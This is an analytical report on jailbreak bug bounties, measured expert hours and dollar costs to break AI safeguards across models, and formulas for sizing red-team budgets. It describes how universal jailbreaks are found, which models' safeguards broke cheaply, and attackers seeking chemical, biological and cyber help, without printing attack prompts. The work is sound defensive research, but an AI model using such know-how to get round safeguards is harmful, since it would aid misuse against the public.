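Government testers at AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in 2025 during work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reports that AISI's biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. These testers had advantages that most contestants lack, such as custom versions of the system and frequent meetings with OpenAI's engineers.

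### Why a software flaw can earn more than a biology jailbreak

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that an exceptional critical flaw can earn $100,000 plus bonuses. That is more than three times the reward for a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon.

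The top figures exaggerate the difference, though. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns at most $30,000 before bonuses, less than the $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak. Less serious problems with a model's behaviour earn far less than either. Quinn describes a separate OpenAI programme that pays at most $7,500 for safety flaws in its agents.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from what else the finder could do with the discovery. Criminals can use a serious software flaw to steal data or money, and some will pay for it, so a company has to offer enough to compete. A biology jailbreak could do far more harm, but there is little sign of a market for one. A software flaw can also hurt OpenAI directly. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from a small Indian firm, Hacktron, had broken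 into OpenAI. OpenAI raised its security rewards about six weeks later, although the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other.

Software flaws are also easier to price. Engineers can usually repair a flaw and confirm that the repair works, whereas blocking one jailbreak may leave many similar ones. When OpenAI started its security bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Anthropic also points out that the industry has no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. A company that promised $172,000 for every jailbreak could pay many times for the same weakness.

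### Jailbreakers who work without a prize

Some of the best-known jailbreakers publish their results even when no one offers a bounty. One of them, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026. He claimed to have obtained answers on cyberattacks and chemistry (VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the break as fact.

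Anthropic disputed the claim. According to Kovacs, it concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also found no sign in recent usage that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Anthropic told Insurance Journal (2026) that, before the release, external testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty for Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

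These accounts are mostly compatible, because a universal jailbreak is a much higher standard than a few forbidden answers. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN counted 91 that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 that worked on Opus 4.7. The firm has a commercial interest in jailbreaks. It also lost access to Fable 5 before it could finish testing, so the true number for that model may be higher. Depending on what counts as a break, Fable 5's safeguards broke on the first day, within days, or not at all in 1,000 hours of paid testing.

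Jailbreaks developed without pay do not always get past a stronger filter. Pliny's earlier "God-Mode" jailbreak works on models without classifiers, but it was not among the successful attacks in Anthropic's first private bounty, where contestants could have earned money with it. Attention or a dislike of restrictions may be enough to motivate attackers like Pliny, as it seems to be for some game crackers.

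### Whether larger prizes brought faster breaks

Four pairs of contests had different prizes and otherwise looked fairly similar. The table lists them in order of date.

| Comparison | Change in prize | Change in result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first private bounty and its public demo | From $15,000 to $30,000 in total | From no universal jailbreak to one | Open entry, fewer questions, instant grading and probably less strict filters |
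| Gray Swan's two contests in 2025 | From $171,800 to $40,000 | From about 420,000 attempts a week to 136,000 | Models, scenarios and the need to hide the attack |
| Anthropic's exchange and two-stage filters | From $25,000 to $35,000 | From one universal jailbreak to none in the bounty | Filters, half the questions and the rewards for partial success |
| OpenAI's bounties in April and July 2026 | From $25,000 to $50,000 | Secret | A newer model and no closing date |

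Anthropic's first two contests are weak evidence for the effect of money, because they involved similar amounts of effort and produced only one universal jailbreak between them. If both systems had been equally hard to break, that jailbreak would have had a 44% chance of being found in the demo.

The demo comes closer to a fair test, because Anthropic introduced the prizes partway through without changing the filters or questions. Nobody passed in the two days before the announcement, and four contestants passed in the five days after it. Four successes spread at random over the week would all fall after the announcement about 26% of the time. But all four came in the last two days, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Contestants may have been building on what they had learned earlier in the week, or the prizes may have attracted stronger people who needed a few days to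 succeed, and a single contest can't show which.

Gray Swan's contests suggest that a larger pool attracts more effort. Applying the formula from the section on software flaws to attempts per week,

e = ln(420,000 ÷ 136,000) ÷ ln(171,800 ÷ 40,000) ≈ 0.8.

That is higher than the 0.3 for all flaws at Google, but the estimate rests on only two contests, and the organisers may have offered more money when they expected a larger crowd. Even if 0.8 is right, differences between models matter more than the size of the prize. Claude Opus 4.5 was 17 times harder to break than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the prize would have to rise about 35-fold to offset that difference.

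When Anthropic raised its top reward to $35,000, contestants found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate per query as before. If the filters had also become harder to break, that could have hidden an effect of the larger prize. Testing of the newest filters found only one such vulnerability in 198,000 queries, but that is too little testing to show they are stronger. At the exchange filter's rate of vulnerabilities per query, the same number of queries would turn up one or none about 48% of the time.

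Over a longer period, prizes have risen while breaks have become slower. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. By 2026, contestants were failing to find universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours. These trends don't show whether money attracts attackers, because the safeguards improved at the same time. Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the best models, because the work has become more technical. A developer may therefore have to pay more to get the same amount of testing.

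Gray Swan could run the randomised test described in the first section on its existing platform. It would double the prizes for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and record how many hours participants spent on each scenario before someone first broke it.

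## Measured time and cost to break AI safeguards

A new contest usually changes the prize, the rules and the contestants together, so it is hard to tell which of them affected the result. Results from professional testers are easier to compare because their pay doesn't depend on which AI model they break. Differences between the AI models therefore mostly reflect how hard each safeguard is to beat (D in the simple model).

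### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two years of tests in which the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. They record how long each jailbreak takes to find. The first row of the table comes from the report, and the other two come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team.

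| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 30 |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the first result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but two models are not enough to establish a trend. AISI does not name the models, and if they came from different developers, part of the gap could be the kind of difference in the last row. The second model also required a new attack, whereas the testers broke the first with one that was already public. The ten minutes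 therefore exclude the time someone else spent inventing that attack.

The hours needed to break a safeguard also depend on the attacker's skill. Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric", and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's experts also use automated attacks. Their hours therefore leave out part of the cost.

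Developers seem to be extending their stronger protection beyond biology. In 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The biological jailbreak in Davies's talk took about as long, while the one for other harmful requests took ten minutes. The comparison is loose, because the models were different and Davies did not say what the other requests were about. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

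Davies attributes the improvements to "effort and investment" by developers, such as adding separate filters, rather than to greater model capability. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a Gray Swan contest. Capability explained only 9.7% of the variation in robustness (a correlation of about 0.31). If the comparison covered all 22 models in the spring 2025 contest, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.1 to 0.65, so capability might matter more than this result suggests.

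The comparison within a single model is stronger evidence for Davies's explanation, because the model's general ability was the same for both kinds of request. Even so, the safeguards against one kind took 30 times as long to break as those against the other.

Investment in safeguards helps much less when a developer releases an open model. The UK AI Security Institute notes that attackers can remove the model's refusal training and switch off any filters around it. The developer also cannot patch copies already in use, so a jailbreak can keep working indefinitely, according to *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's examination of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

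### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures the cost of breaking AI safeguards in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attack variants against four leading models in June and July 2026. A program assembled 1,000 of the variants at random from common jailbreak techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

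The forbidden requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each variant on eight requests per area and continued only if it worked on at least four. If it also worked on at least half of another 24, they tested it on the area's full set of 72. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set. Clymer and colleagues define the term more strictly, as a jailbreak that works on any question.

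| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying the average by that number gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. These totals are similar, so most of the nearly fivefold difference in average cost arises because more of the random variants were universal jailbreaks on Grok.

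The red-teamer's skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's variants were universal jailbreaks in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for the other two models, although the red-teamer's variants had a higher average success rate on them too. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of those two models, also withstood all 1,500 variants.

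Timm and colleagues also tested Grok 4.3, an earlier model. The expert variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. This fits Davies's explanation, since a general gain in ability would probably have reduced the number in every area.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear. The July results do not cover any of the models that OpenAI and Google released that autumn.

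### How FAR.AI calculates the cost of a break

The simple average has two weaknesses as an estimate of what an attacker would pay. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and a list of 63 may contain many versions of the same idea. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, which in words is

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

A candidate is one attack variant. In slightly simplified symbols,

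C = c × [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] × (N ÷ W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one query to the model. The attacker first tries each candidate jailbreak on K₁ requests, which FAR.AI set at 8. A share s of the candidates pass this screen, and the attacker then tests those on K requests in total to check their reliability. N is the number of candidates in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try roughly N ÷ W candidates. R corrects for near-duplicates, and it equals 1 if the working jailbreaks are all different and rises as they become more alike.

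FAR.AI set K at 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and 20 out of 1,000 are expected to pass both tests. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate and goes through 50 candidates. If near-duplicates double the search, the cost is

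$0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50.

The table gives FAR.AI's estimates.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

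The costs depend heavily on how carefully the attacker spends. Without the quick screen, the median cost across the five areas rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

The ranking of areas by cost is less reliable, because it depends on how the cost is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives a simple average of $24 for cyber on Grok 4.5, the lowest of that model's areas. By the formula, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok's safeguards broke. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been variations on one idea, which would lower the simple average but not the cost of finding the first jailbreak.

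The biology safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be weaker than the table suggests, because the automated grader that decided whether answers were harmful missed many successful attacks. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of its decisions by hand and found that it had missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but only 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of the harmful answers from every jailbreak, one that worked on all the biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. Ten jailbreaks did pass on Grok 4.3, so the threshold was possible to reach.

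The launch announcement overstates the result for Grok 4.5. It says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from the model in every area, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on it.

### What "over $14,200" means

If a search finds no working jailbreaks, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so FAR.AI sets W to 3 instead. If the pool contained three working jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that the average is below 3, which makes $14,200 a minimum cost rather than an estimate of the actual cost.

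The minimum is the same for all 12 combinations of model and area in which the search found nothing, and it mostly reflects how much searching FAR.AI did. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many variants and still found nothing, the minimum would have risen to about $28,400 with no change in the safeguards. The minimum also can't show further improvement in a model that the search had already failed to break. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but both could score "over $14,200" on this test.

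The figure also applies only to the kinds of attack FAR.AI tested. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses and can be more effective against strong safeguards, but cost more to run. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 variants was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI had already developed one for hacking requests in six hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of expert labour, less than a tenth of the supposed minimum of $14,200. OpenAI updated the safeguards between the two tests, so they may have been weaker when AISI broke them. Even so, a skilled attacker using other methods might spend much less than $14,200.

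Schechter defines the cost to break in terms of the most efficient attacker. FAR.AI found jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at $58, so that figure is roughly an upper limit on the model's cost to break. The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 is not a lower limit, because a more efficient attacker may exist.

The low figures understate the cost for an attacker starting from nothing, because they cover only query fees and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. If building similar tools took $20,000 of work, the first jailbreak would cost almost the same on Grok ($20,058) as on Gemini ($20,278). A large set-up cost would therefore make the ratios between models much smaller, although Timm and colleagues argue that their figures still provide a meaningful relative comparison for attackers without the tools. The estimates also leave out delays from account bans, which Clymer and colleagues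 include in their method.

### Whether payoff could explain the differences

FAR.AI ran the same variants against every model, so payoff cannot explain why some models broke and others did not. Real attackers might still put more effort into a more valuable model, and enough extra effort could offset its stronger defences.

No one seems to have published what an attacker would earn by jailbreaking each model. But all four were their developers' flagship models, and many attackers could probably use an answer from any of them, so the payoffs probably differ far less than the costs. The costs range from $58 to more than $14,200, a difference of at least 245-fold.

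If a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 were worth five times as much as one of Grok 4.5, and the elasticity of effort with respect to payoff were 0.5, attackers would put 2.2 times as much effort into Fable 5. With FAR.AI's costs as the measure of difficulty, Fable 5's safeguards would still last about 110 times as long as Grok 4.5's. They would last 49 times as long even if effort rose in proportion to payoff. The strength of their defences therefore seems to explain most of the differences between these models.

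But the 75% threshold may exaggerate the range. A jailbreak that has an independent 80% chance of working on each request would pass the 72-request test almost nine times in ten, while one with a 65% chance would pass about one time in twenty. A modest improvement in a safeguard can therefore eliminate most universal jailbreaks while many individual requests still get through.

As in the market for uncensored chatbots, a model with weak safeguards lowers the payoff from breaking one with strong safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that attackers will try several models if the first one refuses. If Grok's developer strengthened its safeguards, attackers would have more reason to work on Fable 5, whose safeguards might then fail sooner even though they had not changed.

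One objection is that developers defend most heavily where they expect the most harm, so the strength of a safeguard may simply reflect the expected harm. This plausibly explains some of the differences between areas. Developers have put special effort into preventing biological misuse, and in Davies's example the safeguards on those requests took 30 times as long to break as the safeguards on others.

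However, the harm developers fear differs from the attacker's payoff. A developer who defended in proportion to what attackers could earn would probably start with cyber, since biology jailbreaks seem to have little or no market. Biology may also be easier to defend. The UK AI Security Institute points out that if a type of request has few legitimate uses, a developer can block it with little disruption to ordinary users.

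The objection is weaker when applied to differences between developers. A chemical weapons attack would be equally harmful whichever company's model had helped, but FAR.AI's cost for chemical requests was $102 on Grok, $307 on Gemini and over $14,200 on the other two. In AISI's tests, the gap between developers also appeared when all the requests were about biological misuse. Developers may disagree about how dangerous their models are, but that disagreement would not change what attackers could gain.

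Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both companies have described their methods publicly, so other developers could adopt them.

More recent tests show smaller differences between developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. The table shows its results for three models from November 2026.

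| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

At these rates, the first break would take an average of about 18 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 71 on GPT-6.2 Astra for a chemical request, and about 16 and 34 for a biological one. The gaps between models are much smaller than in FAR.AI's test, but the results are not directly comparable because Gray Swan does not require a universal jailbreak. Biological requests were slightly easier to break than chemical ones on all three models. In FAR.AI's test, by contrast, biology was the only area where the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held, so developers' extra effort on biology does not guarantee that it will be the best-protected area in every test.

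## Sizing a red-team budget against the value of a break

A developer could base the budget for testing its next model on what it expects to lose from a break, the reward at which outside testers stop finding breaks, or what attackers stand to gain. These methods can produce very different budgets for the same model. The current cost of breaking a model is not enough to set the budget for testing the next one.

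### Budgeting from the owner's expected loss

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the best-known method for setting a security budget. The method assumes that a firm knows the chance of an attack, the chance that the attack would succeed, and the loss if it did. Their product is the expected loss. Each extra dollar of security prevents less loss than the one before, so the firm should stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

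For example, suppose that an attack is certain to come, would cost the firm $400,000 and has a 50% chance of succeeding. If spending $100,000 on security would halve that chance, one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas gives

chance of success = 0.5 ÷ (1 + spending ÷ $100,000).

With no extra spending, the expected loss is $200,000. The firm's best choice is to spend $41,421, about 21% of that loss. It then accepts a 35% chance of a successful attack, because reducing the chance further would cost more than it would save.

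Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of such formulas, the best budget is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. The limit is easiest to derive for the second family. If the best budget leaves a fraction exp(−y) of the original risk, then

budget ÷ expected loss = y × exp(−y).

The right-hand side is largest when y is 1, which gives 1 ÷ 2.718, or 37%. (Economists write this limit as 1/e, where e is the mathematical constant, not the elasticity.) In the second family, a modest investment is also not worthwhile for very weak systems. With a $400,000 loss and the same productivity setting, spending pays only if the attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%.

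The 37% limit depends on the assumption that even a small amount of spending helps a little. Suppose instead that a red team needs $26,000 to find a serious flaw and would find nothing for less. A developer with an expected loss of $40,000 should then spend the $26,000, which is 65% of the loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs can raise the percentage and leave open whether the limit holds for all smooth formulas that meet their assumptions. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) points to a paper by Jan Willemson that challenges the 37% figure.

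The method has bigger problems when applied to AI. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, because a firm facing one would not simply weigh average costs against average benefits. A developer also bears only part of the harm from misuse. If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay $50 million, then a budget limit of 37% of the expected loss is $185,000 based on the developer's loss and $3.7 million based on everyone's.

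Gordon and Loeb also treat the chance of an attack as fixed. In their method, security spending makes attacks less likely to succeed but never leads attackers to choose another target. The calculation therefore doesn't account for attacker payoff separately, although payoff may determine whether anyone attacks.

### Paying until the reports stop

A developer can avoid estimating losses by letting testers compete to find flaws. *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002) proposes a market in which the price of finding and reporting a defect measures quality. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) gives an example in which the reward starts at $100, rises by $1 an hour until someone reports a security flaw, and then returns to $100. The company releases the product when the reward reaches $436, after two weeks without a report.

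Ozment also gives a formula for the cost of such a market:

budget = rise per week × number of weeks + number of flaws × starting reward.

If an AI developer offered $5,000 for a universal jailbreak, raised the reward by $1,000 a week and expected six reports in 26 weeks, it would need a budget of $56,000. Six base rewards would total $30,000, and the weekly rises would add at most $26,000 because the reward returns to $5,000 after each report. The number of jailbreaks testers will find is the least certain part of this estimate.

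A company may also pay for reports that it used to get for free. A tester can report a flaw, collect the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals before the company repairs it. Ozment suggests holding back part of the reward if an attack appears before the repair, but this works only if the amount held back is more than criminals would pay.

A more serious problem for AI models is that the reports may never stop, because blocking one jailbreak can leave many similar ones that are easy to find.

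Even if the reports stop, the unclaimed reward is evidence only about people who would rather have the reward than use the jailbreak. Ozment reasons that a product can safely protect information worth up to the unclaimed reward, because a rational criminal would rather report a flaw than risk prison for the same money. That reasoning does not apply to someone who wants to build a weapon.

### Budgeting from the attacker's gain

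For attackers who do want money, the developer can estimate how much they would be willing to spend on a break. A useful measure is the effective stake, which is the smaller of two amounts:

- the income from the break before the developer patches it, and
- the cost of switching to a substitute.

Suppose a seller could earn $5,000 a week from a jailbreak of a well-protected model, and the developer takes four weeks to notice and block it. The jailbreak would bring in $20,000. The example is invented, but $5,000 a week is a little more than the original WormGPT took in during the summer of 2023.

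The seller could also use a weaker model. Breaking it costs $300, roughly what FAR.AI's random search needed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its answers sell for 20% less. Over the four weeks,

cost of switching = $300 + 20% × $20,000 = $4,300.

The effective stake is therefore $4,300. A seller who had to spend more than that to break the stronger model would do better to switch, even though the jailbreak would bring in $20,000.

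If there are three such sellers, they would spend at most $12,900 between them. A developer usually pays more than attackers do for the same work, because it has to vet its testers and handle dangerous material safely. If its costs are twice as high,

budget = 3 × $4,300 × 2 = $25,800.

This is about the same as the $25,000 that OpenAI first offered for a single universal jailbreak.

Matching the attackers' effort does not guarantee that the red team finds every flaw they would find. Let u be the chance that the attackers' combined effort misses a particular flaw. If the red team works before the release, puts in k times as much effort and is equally skilled, then

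chance that the red team misses the flaw and the attackers find it = u^k × (1 − u).

If the red team and the attackers put in equal effort, the chance that the red team misses a flaw and the attackers find it is at most 25%. Testing will probably catch an easy flaw, and neither side is likely to find a very hard one. Doubling the red team's budget to $51,600 lowers the maximum chance to 15%, and tripling it to $77,400 lowers it to 11%. The formula assumes that the two sides search independently. If they tend to overlook the same flaws, the attackers will find fewer of the ones the red team missed, but if the attackers know a trick the red team has never considered, more testing may not help.

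### What changes the budget most

The budget is sensitive to the patch time, the quality of the substitute and how strongly attackers respond to a larger stake. The table changes one or two of these at a time. In the middle column of budgets, attackers' effort rises in proportion to the stake (an elasticity of one). The columns on either side use the elasticities calculated earlier from Google's bug bounty, 0.3 for all flaws and 1.6 for high-merit reports.

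| Case | Effective stake | Budget, elasticity 0.3 | Budget, elasticity 1 | Budget, elasticity 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $4,300 | $25,800 | $25,800 | $25,800 |
| Patch after one week | $1,300 | $18,000 | $7,800 | $3,800 |
| Patch after eight weeks | $8,300 | $31,400 | $49,800 | $73,900 |
| Substitute's answers sell for the same price | $300 | $11,600 | $1,800 | $400 |
| Substitute's answers sell for half as much | $10,300 | $33,500 | $61,800 | $104,400 |
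| No substitute | $20,000 | $40,900 | $120,000 | $301,800 |
| No substitute, patch after one week | $5,000 | $27,000 | $30,000 | $32,800 |

The availability of substitutes affects the stake most. Going from a perfect substitute to none raises the stake 67-fold, while going from a one-week patch to an eight-week patch raises it about sixfold. This ranking is the same for every elasticity, because both changes affect the budget only through the stake. But the elasticity determines how much either change raises the budget. If no substitute exists, the budget is about seven times as large at an elasticity of 1.6 as at 0.3.

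Google's figures describe people who report flaws legally, and criminals may respond differently. A developer can't measure most of the other inputs precisely, but it can usually tell whether attackers have a good substitute for its model. The developer of the most capable model should be especially careful, since its customers may not be able to get the same answers elsewhere.

The developer also doesn't control the substitute. If the weaker model's safeguards improved until they cost $14,200 to break, the cost of switching would rise to $18,200 and the budget, at an elasticity of one, to $109,200. A budget based on attackers' gains therefore needs revising whenever another company improves its safeguards or withdraws a model. A good, free open model would lower both the cost of switching and the budget.

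### Attackers with a budget and a goal

A terrorist group wants to achieve a goal rather than make a profit, so the most it would spend on a jailbreak is its whole budget or the cost of the cheapest other route to that goal, whichever is smaller. If an open model would help just as much, the group has no reason to spend anything on a jailbreak, but if nothing else would help, it might spend everything it has.

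RAND's published attacker classes give an idea of these budgets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them from a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
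| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 leading experts | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

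Class 3 also includes insiders, who have far less money but already have access. RAND matches each class to a security level, a set of measures that should be enough to stop attackers in that class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let the company decide which attackers it needs to keep out, and the company then looks up the measures required. They warn that the two highest levels may require government help.

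RAND's classes describe operations to steal a company's secrets, not jailbreak its models, but they are a useful comparison for sizing a red team. Ten people working full-time for "several months" would put in about 9,600 hours if that means six months. Contestants in Anthropic's first private bounty spent roughly 4,720 hours, about half as much. A class 4 operation, with 100 people working 2,000 hours each, would take 200,000 hours, more than 40 times the contestants' total.

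At the same twofold cost ratio, a developer would have to spend $2 million to match one class 3 attacker that spent its full $1 million. This is about 78 times the $25,800 budget for three sellers, although the model and its safeguards are the same.

A developer facing a wealthy attacker may gain more from making the model's weights harder to steal than from more red-teaming. A state that can steal the weights can run the model without its safeguards. If theft would cost the state $5 million, raising the cost of a jailbreak from $5 million to $50 million adds little protection.

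### From attacker effort to a testing requirement

Safety cases provide a way to set a testing requirement without putting a price on the attacker's success. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the risk from novices is

yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success.

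Safeguards reduce the chance of success by making each attempt take longer. As an example with invented numbers, suppose novices make ten serious attempts a year and each attempt needs 100 answers. Without safeguards, a novice can use five answers a day, so the work takes 20 days. Half the novices are willing to spend that long, but only 5% would spend 80 days. Each novice who gets all the answers has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage.

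Without safeguards, the expected harm is 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 × $1 billion = $100 million a year. If the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would add 60 days, only 5% of novices finish and the harm falls to $10 million. (Clymer and colleagues also subtract the risk that would exist without the AI model, which is zero in this example.)

The developer can run the same calculation backwards to find how strong the safeguards need to be. If it accepts at most $20 million of expected harm, it can let no more than 10% of novices finish. Assuming their patience runs out at a steady rate, the safeguards have to add at least 42 days. The developer could hire ten testers and give each 42 days to get the 100 answers. At $1,000 a day each, that would cost $420,000, about 16 times the budget for the three sellers. This calculation doesn't depend on what the novices would earn.

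The testers have to be at least as capable as the attackers for this to work. Clymer and colleagues want them to be more skilled on average than novices, with the same information and a cash budget. They should also have no shares in the company, because a successful break could delay a release and cost them money.

Testing also has to continue after release, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. In the safety case, the developer has one month to respond when the estimated risk approaches the limit. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline by simulating the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. The risk took three months to exceed the limit, because a novice needs a long time to complete an attempt. A month would be far too slow if someone could do serious harm in a single day with a few answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

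The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar process. A developer should state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, and then describe the safeguards. Next it should gather evidence with the help of outside testers, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The choice of attacker largely determines the budget, although none of these steps sets one. A developer defending against a novice with $30,000 needs much less testing than one defending against a class 4 state group.

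These methods also rely on estimates that nobody can check directly. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". If 20% of novices in the example, rather than 5%, were willing to spend 80 days, the expected harm with the same safeguards would be $40 million, double the limit. According to NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, companies may be unable to reproduce the time, resources and specialist knowledge of a real attacker. Some realistic tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run.

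### Dividing the money

A developer can spend its budget on automated tests, staff, bounties or faster patching. Automated tests are a sensible place to start because they are cheap. FAR.AI's random search of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $5,000. Skilled testers can then focus on attacks that the automated tests missed, which matters most for models that withstand those tests.

Faster patching can be worth more than extra testing. In the example with three sellers and an elasticity of one, shortening the patch time from four weeks to one reduces the necessary testing budget from $25,800 to $7,800. The faster response is therefore worth up to $18,000 to the developer, or up to $90,000 if the sellers had no substitute.

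Fixes are delayed partly because developers are slow to learn about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Setting up a reporting channel would probably cost much less than finding the same jailbreaks again with a red team.

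Bounties reach people with skills the developer's own staff may lack, and the developer pays only for results. But raising a bounty to attract more reports can be expensive, because the higher reward also goes to people who would have reported a break anyway. If the number of breaks reported grows as the reward raised to the power e, where e is again the elasticity,

cost of one extra break = reward × (1 + 1/e).

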